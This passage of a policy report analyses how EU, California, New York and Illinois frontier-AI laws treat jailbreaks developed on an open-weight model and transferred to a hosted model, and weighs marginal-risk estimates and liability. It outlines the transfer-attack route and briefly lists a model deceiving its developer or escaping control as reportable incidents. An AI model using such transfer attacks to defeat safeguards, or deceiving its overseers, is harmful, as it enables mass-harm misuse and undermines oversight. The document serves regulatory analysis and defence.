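The developer could also set a clearer trigger in advance. Its original report must describe foreseeable conditions under which its case for B's safety would no longer hold, and it must update the report if one of them occurs. The developer could set a threshold for the success rate of jailbreaks from newly released open models and promise a new assessment if the rate exceeds it. That would be a sensible use of the measure, but the developer is free to choose vaguer conditions.

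Routine updates are less likely to reveal the problem. Providers must normally update the report on their most capable models every six months, but can skip this if the model's capabilities, propensities (tendencies to behave in certain ways) and affordances (which include its tools and access) haven't changed. A new surrogate could improve attacks on B without changing any of these in B, so B's developer could still skip the update unless it had noticed the problem.

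Incidents involving a "similar model" are another possible trigger. The code defines similarity by capabilities, propensities and affordances, so a small surrogate wouldn't normally count as similar to B. The definition doesn't include the internal similarity that predicted transfer in experiments by Angell and colleagues.

All of this depends on B's developer finding out that jailbreaks from A work on B. The chapter suggests several ways to monitor a model after release, such as rewarding people who report flaws and checking public forums and software repositories. None of these would reveal a jailbreak that a group kept to itself. A's releaser has no duty to warn B's developer directly.

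### Where one company's release already changes another's duties

Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect their models against theft and unauthorized access. At a minimum, the protections must take account of insiders and of outside attackers comparable to ten experienced security professionals with several months and up to €1 million. But the commitment doesn't apply to a model if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. Releasing the weights of a more capable model would therefore free a closed model's developer from this commitment for that model, even though the closed model hadn't changed.

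This makes sense as a judgment about theft, because a thief has little reason to steal B's weights if a better model is freely available. The exemption uses marginal-risk reasoning, which in this case reduces a company's duties.

The exemption is based only on capabilities, so it doesn't account for another possible reason to steal weights. A stolen model could be a good surrogate for the same company's newer models, especially if they started from identical weights, as in the image experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues. Nobody has shown that this holds for current hosted models.

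The exemption probably wouldn't apply in the test case, because the group would have little reason to jailbreak B if A were more capable. Commitment 6 is more interesting as a precedent for a rule on transfer, which could require B's developer to retest B whenever a new open model made B's safeguards easier to defeat. Measure 7.6 partly does this, but only after the developer has reason to think its assessment is wrong.

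### Guidelines, amendments and what the AI Office could do

The chapter went through several drafts, but signatories committed to the final version of July 2025. Wording about transfer in an earlier draft might help someone interpret the chapter, but it wouldn't create a duty. The Commission's guidelines from the same month mainly explain which models and companies the rules cover, and largely leave the method of assessing systemic risk to the code.

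The main changes to the Act in 2026 concern subjects other than jailbreaks. The amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category from models with systemic risk, until December 2027 or August 2028. They also ban systems that generate child sexual abuse images or non-consensual sexually explicit content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). While the amendments were still being negotiated, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay didn't directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

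A workshop report from the European Commission's AI Office, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, covers the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators but not the attacks they should try. B's developer must normally involve such evaluators, who would be well placed to test B against jailbreaks from open models.

The AI Office could get both A's releaser and B's developer to consider transfer by issuing a short notice, without amending the Act or the code. When signatories identify risks, they must take into account relevant information that the AI Office sends them or publishes for them. The notice wouldn't settle whether the harm stems from A. The same duty covers information from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes if the AI Office endorses it for this purpose. The UK and US institutes helped found that network,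 so the kind of transfer test they could already run might carry more legal weight in the EU than in either of their own countries.

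## State frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their wording. The earliest, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025. In March 2026 she signed amendments aligning it with California's law, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

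None of the duties or definitions in these laws mention jailbreaks, published weights or attacks that carry over from one model to another. But all three laws define catastrophic risk in words that, read literally, could cover an open-weight model's contribution to harm done with a closed model, such as when a jailbreak developed on the first works on the second. This reading matters only if the open-weight model is very large, and most models known to have been used to develop such jailbreaks are small.

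### Small surrogates fall outside all three laws

The laws apply to frontier models, which are foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic-risk duties. A foundation model has broad training data, general output and many possible uses. Small surrogates such as Qwen3-8B fall well short of the EU's threshold, and probably no surrogate in the published experiments comes near the state threshold.

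The count includes fine-tuning and other material changes that a developer makes to an earlier model. If a company makes a small model by cutting down a frontier model, the larger model's total might therefore count toward the small one's, but it probably wouldn't if the company trained the small model from scratch on the larger model's answers.

The laws don't cover a small model just because a big company releases it. Even if Google is a frontier developer because of its Gemini models, Gemma 3 12B would still be too small for the laws to cover. California and Illinois encourage, but don't require, frontier developers to report serious incidents involving their smaller models.

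California's whistleblower rules are a partial exception because their definition of catastrophic risk covers any foundation model, not just frontier models. An employee who handles such risks at a frontier developer could therefore be legally protected when raising a concern about a small open model, provided the employee had reasonable cause to believe the danger was specific and substantial. The Illinois rules use the narrower definition, and New York has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

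Most of the important duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trained a frontier model must still publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents. But in all three states, only large developers can be fined for breaking these duties, so a smaller company could ignore them with little legal risk.

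The California Legislature deliberately left out smaller models to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier. It acknowledged in its findings that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be needed. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. These reviews are meant to keep the definition of a frontier model at the frontier, so they are unlikely to extend the law to small surrogate models.

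### Publishing weights counts as deployment

Suppose A took more than 10^26 operations to train and a large frontier developer releases it. Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing A's weights clearly qualifies. The words "modification" and "copying" describe downloadable weights better than API access.

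The definition excludes access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A releaser could therefore give A to security testers first without deploying it, but releasing it to the public would count as deployment.

The Illinois General Assembly widened this exception to include access mainly for research. A developer could publish weights under a research-only license and argue that it hadn't deployed the model under Illinois law and so owed no transparency report there. The argument might fail if anyone could download the files, and a license wouldn't stop the group in the test case. The developer's other duties would mostly remain, because the definition of catastrophic risk also covers developing, storing and using a model.

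A large developer that deploys a frontier model must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. Whether a developer releasing an open-weight model has to consider jailbreaks that carry over to closed models therefore depends mainly on what counts as a catastrophic risk.

### Can A's release contribute to harm that B helped with?

The definition is the same in all three states, and it has several parts:

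- The risk must be foreseeable and material.
- The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model must "materially contribute" to the harm.
- The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- The incident must involve "a frontier model" doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

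The final part requires a frontier model to do something dangerous, but not necessarily the model whose deployment contributed to the harm. If B is also above 10^26, A's release could contribute to an incident in which B gave the weapons help. On a literal reading, A's releaser can't exclude the test case just because B gave the dangerous answers. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which slightly favors this reading.

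The legislators probably had a single model in mind throughout, though. A large developer's transparency report must cover catastrophic risks "from the frontier model", which most naturally means risks from what that model does. A court could reasonably read the whole definition the same way.

Whether B's help fits the definition also depends on the kind of harm. Instructions for making a biological weapon would fit. Advice that human hackers used to shut down a power grid probably wouldn't, because the model itself has to carry out the cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. An attack by a jailbroken AI agent that the group left to act on its own might qualify. The EU's code has no such condition for large-scale cyberattacks, so it covers more versions of the test case.

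A's releaser could hardly argue that the route was unforeseeable, since NTIA described it in 2024 and NIST did so again in 2025. The releaser could more plausibly argue that A's contribution isn't material. The laws don't define "materially contribute" and contain no separate marginal-risk test, so the releaser could cite the many other available surrogates as part of this argument. After an attack, a prosecutor could point out that the jailbreak did in fact come from A, but the releaser has to judge before publication, without measurements, whether releasing A will make a real difference.

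Even if transfer counted as a catastrophic risk from A, the releaser's duties would be poorly suited to it. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and the developer bases its mitigations on those assessments. Like the EU's capability tiers, these assessments could easily miss a good surrogate. A releaser that tested only what A itself could do would probably comply with SB 53.

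### What the exclusions do to the claim

SB 53 excludes risks from information that a model outputs if the public can get it in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. If the group could have found B's instructions in a textbook, neither company has to count the risk. But B's developer can't use this exclusion to argue that a stripped open-weight model would have given the same answer. NIST's draft guidelines and NTIA's marginal-risk test both allow that comparison.

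Beyond that, the exclusion does little for A's releaser. The jailbreak the group took from A contains no weapons information, and its text often comes from search software rather than A's output. The releaser also can't use the exclusion to argue that Llama 2 or Qwen3-8B could have replaced A, because those are foundation models too. That argument has to be made under "materially contribute".

Another exclusion covers harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. B is software, so A's releaser could try to describe the test case as A in combination with B. But the two models never interact, so this may not count as a combination. Even if it does, the releaser still has to show that A made no material contribution. The main definition already raises that issue, so the exclusion adds almost nothing to the releaser's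 defense.

It doesn't help B's developer either. The group may have used A and jailbreak-search software against B, but B provided the expert help and so contributed materially under any interpretation.

### What B's developer must disclose about its safeguards

A large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it applies mitigations, reviews whether they are adequate before deployment, and uses third parties to assess how well they work. When it deploys B, it must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It could meet these requirements without reporting how often jailbreaks succeed on B or whether its testers practiced on open models.

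The developer can also redact its documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer could reasonably redact a collection of working jailbreaks, but it could also use the provision to hide an embarrassing jailbreak success rate.

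Two other rules could make transfer matter to B's developer. In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. If B's framework promised a test with jailbreaks from each major open release, skipping the test would break the law. A company that promises only "rigorous red-teaming" takes on far less legal risk, so the rule gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

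The other rule forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. B's developer would probably violate this rule if it knew that jailbreaks from A regularly got weapons help out of B but told the public that B's safeguards reliably prevented this. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The rule limits what the developer can claim after finding transfer, but doesn't require the developer to look for it.

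### When a transferred jailbreak becomes a reportable incident

Discovering that a jailbreak from A works on B is not a reportable event by itself in any of the three states. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which is one of the following:

- someone gets unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
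- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The group never accesses the weights of B, the closed model, and anyone may download those of A, the open-weight model. B complies with a user's prompt, which is different from deceiving its developer or escaping control. The only remaining ground for a report is harm from a catastrophic risk, so B's developer probably doesn't have to report anything until the casualties or damage reach the law's thresholds. If B helped the group design a weapon and police seized it before it caused harm, the developer would probably have nothing to report.

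Once the harm has happened, B's developer must report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. On the reporting form, it must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use of a model was involved. It doesn't have to explain how the group got past B's safeguards or where the group developed the jailbreak. The EU's code, by contrast, requires a report to analyze the root cause.

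A's releaser might also have to report the incident. The duty covers any incident "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models, and an attack first practiced on A arguably pertains to A if the release contributed materially. But as under the EU's code, the releaser might never learn of the connection, because B's developer has no duty to tell the releaser about it.

State officials can share incident reports with other parts of government, and the reports are exempt from public-records laws. The laws don't provide for sharing them with other AI companies. Another company whose hosted model had the same weakness might therefore never learn of the jailbreak through this system, even after a catastrophe.

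### Where New York and Illinois differ

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Framework | Describes the developer's approach | Describes "in detail" how the developer handles each subject | Describes the developer's approach |
| Access that isn't deployment | Mainly for development or evaluation | Mainly for development or evaluation | Mainly for research, development or evaluation |
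| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine for breaking the main duties | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The 72-hour limit starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it isn't certain. But the report can be as brief as one in California, so officials in New York and Illinois would learn of the harm sooner but might learn nothing about jailbreak transfer.

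New York has the easiest way to fix this. A new office in its Department of Financial Services can write rules under the RAISE Act and may consider extra reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident and for "sharing plans and protocols". The office could require a developer to explain how attackers got around a model's safeguards and whether they used an open model to prepare. It couldn't lower the compute threshold by rule, because the threshold is part of the statute, so it would mostly collect this information from hosts.

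The New York State Senate's text also preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. In the test case, A's releaser could blame B's weak safeguards, B's developer could blame the release of A, and both could blame the group. The provision allows these arguments but gives a court no way to choose between them.

Hochul's approval message, which appears in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), also allowed a developer to describe the limits of its knowledge when reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated third party had modified. The amended act's reporting rules don't include this language. It wouldn't have fitted the test case exactly, since the group leaves A unmodified, but A's releaser would know just as little about what the group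 had done.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits. A large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

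Auditors check whether the developer followed the law's transparency rules and its own framework. They don't have to attack the model themselves. If B's framework included a test against jailbreaks from open models, the auditor could ask for the results and report any failure to run it. But the audit doesn't require B to include such a test, so if the framework didn't mention one, B could get a clean report without ever running it.

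Illinois requires developers to report incidents from January 2027, but it doesn't require them to write a framework until 2028. This gap may not matter much in practice, because a company that already has a framework for California could publish the same document.

### Would California's vetoed SB 1047 have covered the case?

California nearly enacted a much stronger law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) passed both houses in August 2024. It would have forbidden a developer to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon. None of the three enacted laws forbids a release. If transfer had counted under SB 1047, the bill could in principle have kept A's weights private.

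The bill's duties extended to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, fine-tuned copies and copies combined with other software. The group's unmodified download of A would therefore have been a derivative. It is harder to say whether a copy that the group used only for practice "materially enabled" the harm, but it could have if the group wouldn't have got past B's safeguards without it.

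The bill's exclusion for combined software would have been a serious obstacle. It covered a model combined with other software, "including other models", if the covered model didn't materially contribute to the other software's ability to cause or enable the harm. B already had the knowledge to help with the weapon, and the group's practice on A added nothing to it. A's releaser would have argued that A contributed to the group's ability to use B, not to B's own ability. The state could have replied that B couldn't enable the harm while its safeguards held, so whatever defeated them contributed to its ability to do so. The releaser's argument seems closer to the wording, as long as using one model and then the other counts as combining them.

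SB 53 dropped SB 1047's phrase "including other models", and its test is whether the model contributed to the harm, not to another program's ability to cause it. This makes it slightly easier to attribute harm from a transferred jailbreak to the open-weight model than under SB 1047. The consequences are far milder, though, because SB 53 mainly requires disclosure.

Another part of SB 1047 came close to describing an attack by one model on another. A developer's safety protocol had to explain how its tests addressed the possible use of its model "to make post-training modifications" that could enable critical harm. The bill defined these modifications to include removing safeguards against misuse. A jailbreak bypasses the target model's safeguards for one conversation without changing the model, so it probably isn't a modification. If it were, a developer would have had to consider whether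 people could use its model to defeat the safeguards of other covered models.

The bill was broader than SB 53 on cyberattacks. It covered cases where a model gave "precise instructions" for an attack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. That would have included such an attack by human hackers who followed B's advice.

But some of the bill's duties would have been nearly impossible to meet for a private copy of A. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace critical harms to the model or derivative that caused them. Nobody can trace practice on a group's own computers. The shutdown and incident-reporting duties applied only to copies that the developer controlled, so they wouldn't have covered the group's copy.

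A small surrogate would also have fallen outside SB 1047, whose initial threshold was 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in training costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, partly because of this focus on size. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, warned that smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered. He was referring to models that are themselves dangerous, but his objection also applies to surrogates. A year later, SB 53 kept the compute threshold and dropped the cost test.

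Neither Newsom's message nor the findings that open SB 53 mention jailbreak transfer. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and as a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. A commitment on transfer is therefore most likely to appear in companies' own frameworks, which SB 53 requires large developers to publish, so outsiders can check for one. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI, which is not specific to these state laws, does not list transfer among the misuse risks of publishing weights.

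### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Congress can pre-empt state laws by passing a federal law that displaces them. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In November 2025, Republican lawmakers were looking for a way to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

Then in June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the affected laws are those related to AI development, which would probably include all three frontier-model acts.

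The 269-page draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). When Pritzker signed the Illinois law a month later, he said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to the Daily Herald.

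The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in late October 2026, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, which also describes White House opposition to the state laws and a court fight over Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. It has contested every federal attempt to do so since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (29 November 2026). California's law therefore still seems to be in force, and the New York and Illinois laws will probably take effect in January.

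## How to estimate what one more open release adds, and who should answer for it

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's formula for rare, severe events multiplies the impact of an attack by the increase in likelihood that a model causes. Splitting both factors into smaller parts gives a rough estimate for the test case, where a group develops a jailbreak on open-weight model A and uses it on hosted model B:

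added harm = attempts × chance that a success goes undetected × harm per success × (success rate with the new model − success rate without it) − harm avoided because defenders also study the model

| Term | Meaning | What anyone has measured |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Serious harmful requests that attackers send to hosted models in a year | Hosts can count those they notice, but no total seems to be public |
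| Chance that a success goes undetected | Share of successes that the host doesn't catch in time to prevent harm | Not measured for transferred attacks |
| Harm per success | Damage done with B's help, beyond what the attacker could do without it | Capability tests give indirect evidence |
| Success rate with the new model | How often attackers get past B's safeguards when they can practice on A | Measured for some surrogates and attacks, on fixed lists of requests |
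| Success rate without it | The best they could do with older surrogates, public templates and direct queries | Measured in pieces, rarely with the same target and number of tries |
| Harm avoided | Attacks that fail because someone studied A and warned or equipped the hosts | Not measured |

Published transfer rates measure how often jailbreaks developed on an open model work on a closed one. Estimating what the open model adds also requires the success rate attackers would have had without it. If practicing on open model A gets an attacker past closed model B's safeguards 40 percent of the time, and practicing on Qwen3-8B would have done the same, A adds nothing to the attacker's success rate.

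Harm per success should also be measured against what attackers could do with open models instead. The most advanced open models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A transferred jailbreak is therefore most useful to an attacker who can't wait for open models to catch up.

The formula makes an important simplification by treating attempts and detection as fixed. A convenient surrogate could encourage more people to try, and practicing on it privately could help them avoid being noticed. A fuller estimate would calculate the whole product with and without A and take the difference.

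### A six-step method for marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for assessing the marginal risk of open models. They had in mind people misusing the open model itself, but each step has a counterpart for transfer:

1. Identify the threat, including the attackers and their resources. Here it is a group with a decent computer and an account with B's host.
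2. Describe the risk that exists without the open model. People already jailbreak hosted models with templates and direct queries.
3. Describe the existing defenses, which for B are refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and account bans.
4. Look for evidence that the open model adds risk. For transfer, this means the difference in success rates.
5. Ask how easily the defenses could adapt. B's developer can train against jailbreaks found on A if someone shares them.
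6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how often the host would catch a transferred attack.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and judged six of them incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. They add that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed but can't show by itself that open models increase the risk. The same is true of most research on transfer.

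Using this method, Kapoor and colleagues found a low marginal risk from using open models to search for software flaws, but a considerable one from using them to make intimate images of people without their consent. Searching for flaws is often legitimate work, so a host can have trouble telling an attacker from a security professional, even with full logs.

They caution that the method isn't a complete guide to release decisions. It doesn't weigh benefits against risks or account for the downsides of withholding a model, it covers only known risks, and it can't make companies coordinate. Coordination matters especially for transfer, because only A's releaser can test A before publication and only B's developer can see how B's safeguards respond.

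Expert estimates could fill in the missing terms. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical rates and incident reports, and then estimates how much the models add. Experts review each scenario. To check the process, the researchers gave one cybersecurity reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified. A similar estimate for jailbreak transfer would have to begin with the hosts' own records of misuse.

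### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Attackers make 1,000 serious attempts a year on hosted models, and hosts miss half of those that succeed. At first, 1 percent succeed. Eight open models then come out one after another, and each raises the success rate by half a percentage point, to a final 5 percent.

Each release adds 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.005 = 2.5 undetected successes a year, and all eight together add 20, before counting any benefit from defenders' research.

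| Releases so far | Success rate | Undetected successes a year | Added by the latest release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 5 | – | – |
| 1 | 1.5% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 10 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 8 | 5.0% | 25 | 2.5 | 20 |

Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds no more than three undetected successes a year. If it compares each model with the situation just before that model's release, all eight pass and the total grows fivefold. The second model already fails if the regulator instead compares each one with the situation before the first release.

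Relative increases can hide the growth even more. The first release raises the success rate by half, from 1 to 1.5 percent, while the eighth raises it by only a ninth, from 4.5 to 5 percent, yet each adds 2.5 undetected successes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms for this reason, and points out that a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from shark attacks.

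The terms that nobody has measured could easily change the result. If studying each new model let defenders prevent one undetected success a year, the eight releases would add 12 instead of 20. If it let them prevent three, there would be four fewer undetected successes than at the start. Detection matters just as much. If a surrogate left the success rate at 5 percent but helped attackers hide, so that hosts missed 60 percent of successes instead of 50 percent, it would add five undetected successes, twice as many as a half-point rise in the success rate would add.

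An effect of half a percentage point would also be very hard to detect. By the usual statistical conventions, distinguishing a 4.5 percent success rate from a 5 percent one takes about 28,000 attempts with the new model and as many without it, though trying every request both with and without the model would take fewer. Zou and colleagues used 388 requests in their main test on hosted models, and Luo and Han used 100. A releaser could truthfully report no measurable increase from each of the eight models in the example.

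### When every release passes and the total still grows

Several groups have warned about this pattern, though in writing about dangerous capabilities or weakened safeguards rather than transfer. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) says AI developers can measure risk against a fixed point in the past or against models that already exist. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that with the second baseline, each model may look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

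The second kind of baseline is common. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety frameworks of at least six companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, referred to risk relative to competitors' models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered Google DeepMind's score partly because its framework allowed such comparisons to justify deployment.

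OpenAI's gpt-oss passed this kind of comparison before its open release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was weaker overall than OpenAI's hosted model o3 and, in biology, at most slightly ahead of the best open models, so they judged the marginal risk small. They gave the comparison with existing models more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little once the weights are out. But they warned that a series of open releases could reach dangerous levels without any single large step, and wanted developers to consider absolute risk too.

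Their comparison could not have detected the effect of jailbreaks that carry over to closed models. For biology, the baseline was a version of o3 without refusals, which represented what an attacker could get by jailbreaking a hosted model. Because that baseline already included a complete jailbreak, an open release that made such jailbreaks easier to find would have looked no worse.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI measured gpt-oss against "a moving target" and did so without outside oversight. They write that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

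Medical researchers call a similar problem "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulates a series of updates to a diagnostic model, each slightly worse than the last on one measure of accuracy and better by half as much on another. Under one approval policy, which compared each version only with the last approved one, the final approved model was significantly worse than the original on both measures.

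*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026), which is about replacing one model with another, suggests three remedies: compare every release with a fixed reference, keep a budget for the total decline, or set a target for the whole sequence. In the invented example, a budget of ten extra undetected successes would allow the first four models and block the fifth. That would limit the total, but the fifth developer would be blocked partly because of the four earlier releases, and every developer would have a reason to publish before the budget ran out.

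The main reply is that nobody can recall published weights, so a government can only decide about the next release. NTIA's third condition rests on this reasoning. In the example, blocking a ninth model would still leave 25 undetected successes, and it seems unfair to judge that model by the effects of the other eight. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also starts from the fact that nobody can withdraw open weights, but it concludes that comparing each open release with the previous one is a "slippery slope".

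The reply works for a single decision but not for a standing rule. A regulator that adopts the three-successes limit before the first release is in effect accepting all eight, and should ask whether it would accept 20. Even for the ninth model, which would still add 2.5 successes, the reply shows only that its developer isn't to blame for the earlier ones.

The accumulation is less worrying for transfer than for dangerous capabilities, because B's developer can close the hole that a jailbreak uses, while a capability in an open model stays available for good. If hosts cut the success rate by half a percentage point before each new release, it would stay between 1 and 1.5 percent. But hosts would need to learn about the jailbreaks first, which is hard when attackers practice in private. It would therefore make sense to track the success rate on leading hosted models over time and treat a steady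 rise as a reason to act, while judging each release by what it adds.

### The case for charging the releaser

Making someone answer for an open release could mean giving them a duty to test, a duty to warn hosts, or liability for damage. The arguments below come mostly from the general debate about open weights, and they support some of these options more than others.

One argument is that, as Bengio and colleagues note, developers bear only some of the potential harm from general-purpose AI. They make the point about investment in society's defenses, but it applies strongly to transfer. The company that released A may never hear about the harm in the test case, and a company that expects no consequences has little reason to spend money on a test.

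Another argument is that release is irreversible. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) concludes that developers should open a model only when credible evidence shows that its risks can be managed. Applied to transfer, irreversibility supports testing A before publication, because its releaser cannot withdraw it afterwards. It is a weaker argument for liability, because B's developer can still undo much of the damage to its safeguards after A is out.

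The argument most specific to transfer is that jailbreaks carry over better from some surrogates than from others. In experiments by Angell and colleagues, jailbreaks transferred better after the surrogate had learned from the target's answers. A company that trains its open model on a competitor's replies knows it has done so, and it might fairly owe that competitor more than a company that trained independently. Seger and colleagues, who warned about transfer in 2023, come closest to holding a releaser responsible for it.

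A developer that releases an open model may be liable even if attackers could have used other surrogates. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet some courts would hold all of them liable. Williams and colleagues apply the analogy to AI companies that weaken their safeguards because competitors have done so.

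The analogy only partly fits transfer. Every mine exposed the worker, but an available surrogate contributed nothing to the attack if the group didn't use it. The analogy fits better when attackers develop one jailbreak on several open models at once, as Zou and colleagues did with up to four. In such cases, every model helped, though perhaps no single one was necessary.

Under a stricter test of causation, almost no releaser would be held responsible. Meta's 2025 safety framework, as Williams and colleagues quote it, counts a model as "uniquely enabling" a threat only if the threat would not occur without that model. So many surrogates are already public that hardly any new one could meet that test.

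### The case for charging the host

B's developer controls far more of the factors in the estimate than A's releaser does. It can lower the success rate by training B against new jailbreaks and filtering requests, improve detection by monitoring, reduce attempts by banning accounts, and limit harm by restricting what B will help with. A's releaser can affect the difference in success rates and the benefit to defenders, but mostly before publication. Kapoor et al. and Tse et al. point to some of the same controls, though they were comparing open and closed models in general.

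Attackers can also use public jailbreak templates, which beat transferred attacks on both hosted models in Luo and Han's comparison, so a host that fixed only the jailbreaks from open models would still be exposed. In the wider debate over open weights, GitHub and NTIA pointed to the lack of evidence for restrictions. That objection is even stronger for transfer, because nobody has shown that a recent release made a current hosted model easier to jailbreak.

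The causal link from A to the harm is also weak, since A supplied neither the knowledge nor the intention. Kapoor and colleagues say that the division of responsibility between the developer and the user of an open model is unclear and lacks established norms. Transfer adds a third party, B's developer. Holding A's releaser responsible could also give B's developer less reason to fix its own safeguards.

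*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends that some risk thresholds ignore a model's guardrails, because jailbreaks and fine-tuning defeat nearly all of them. Under this demanding standard, B's developer would have to judge B as if a jailbreak had already worked, regardless of whether the jailbreak came from A.

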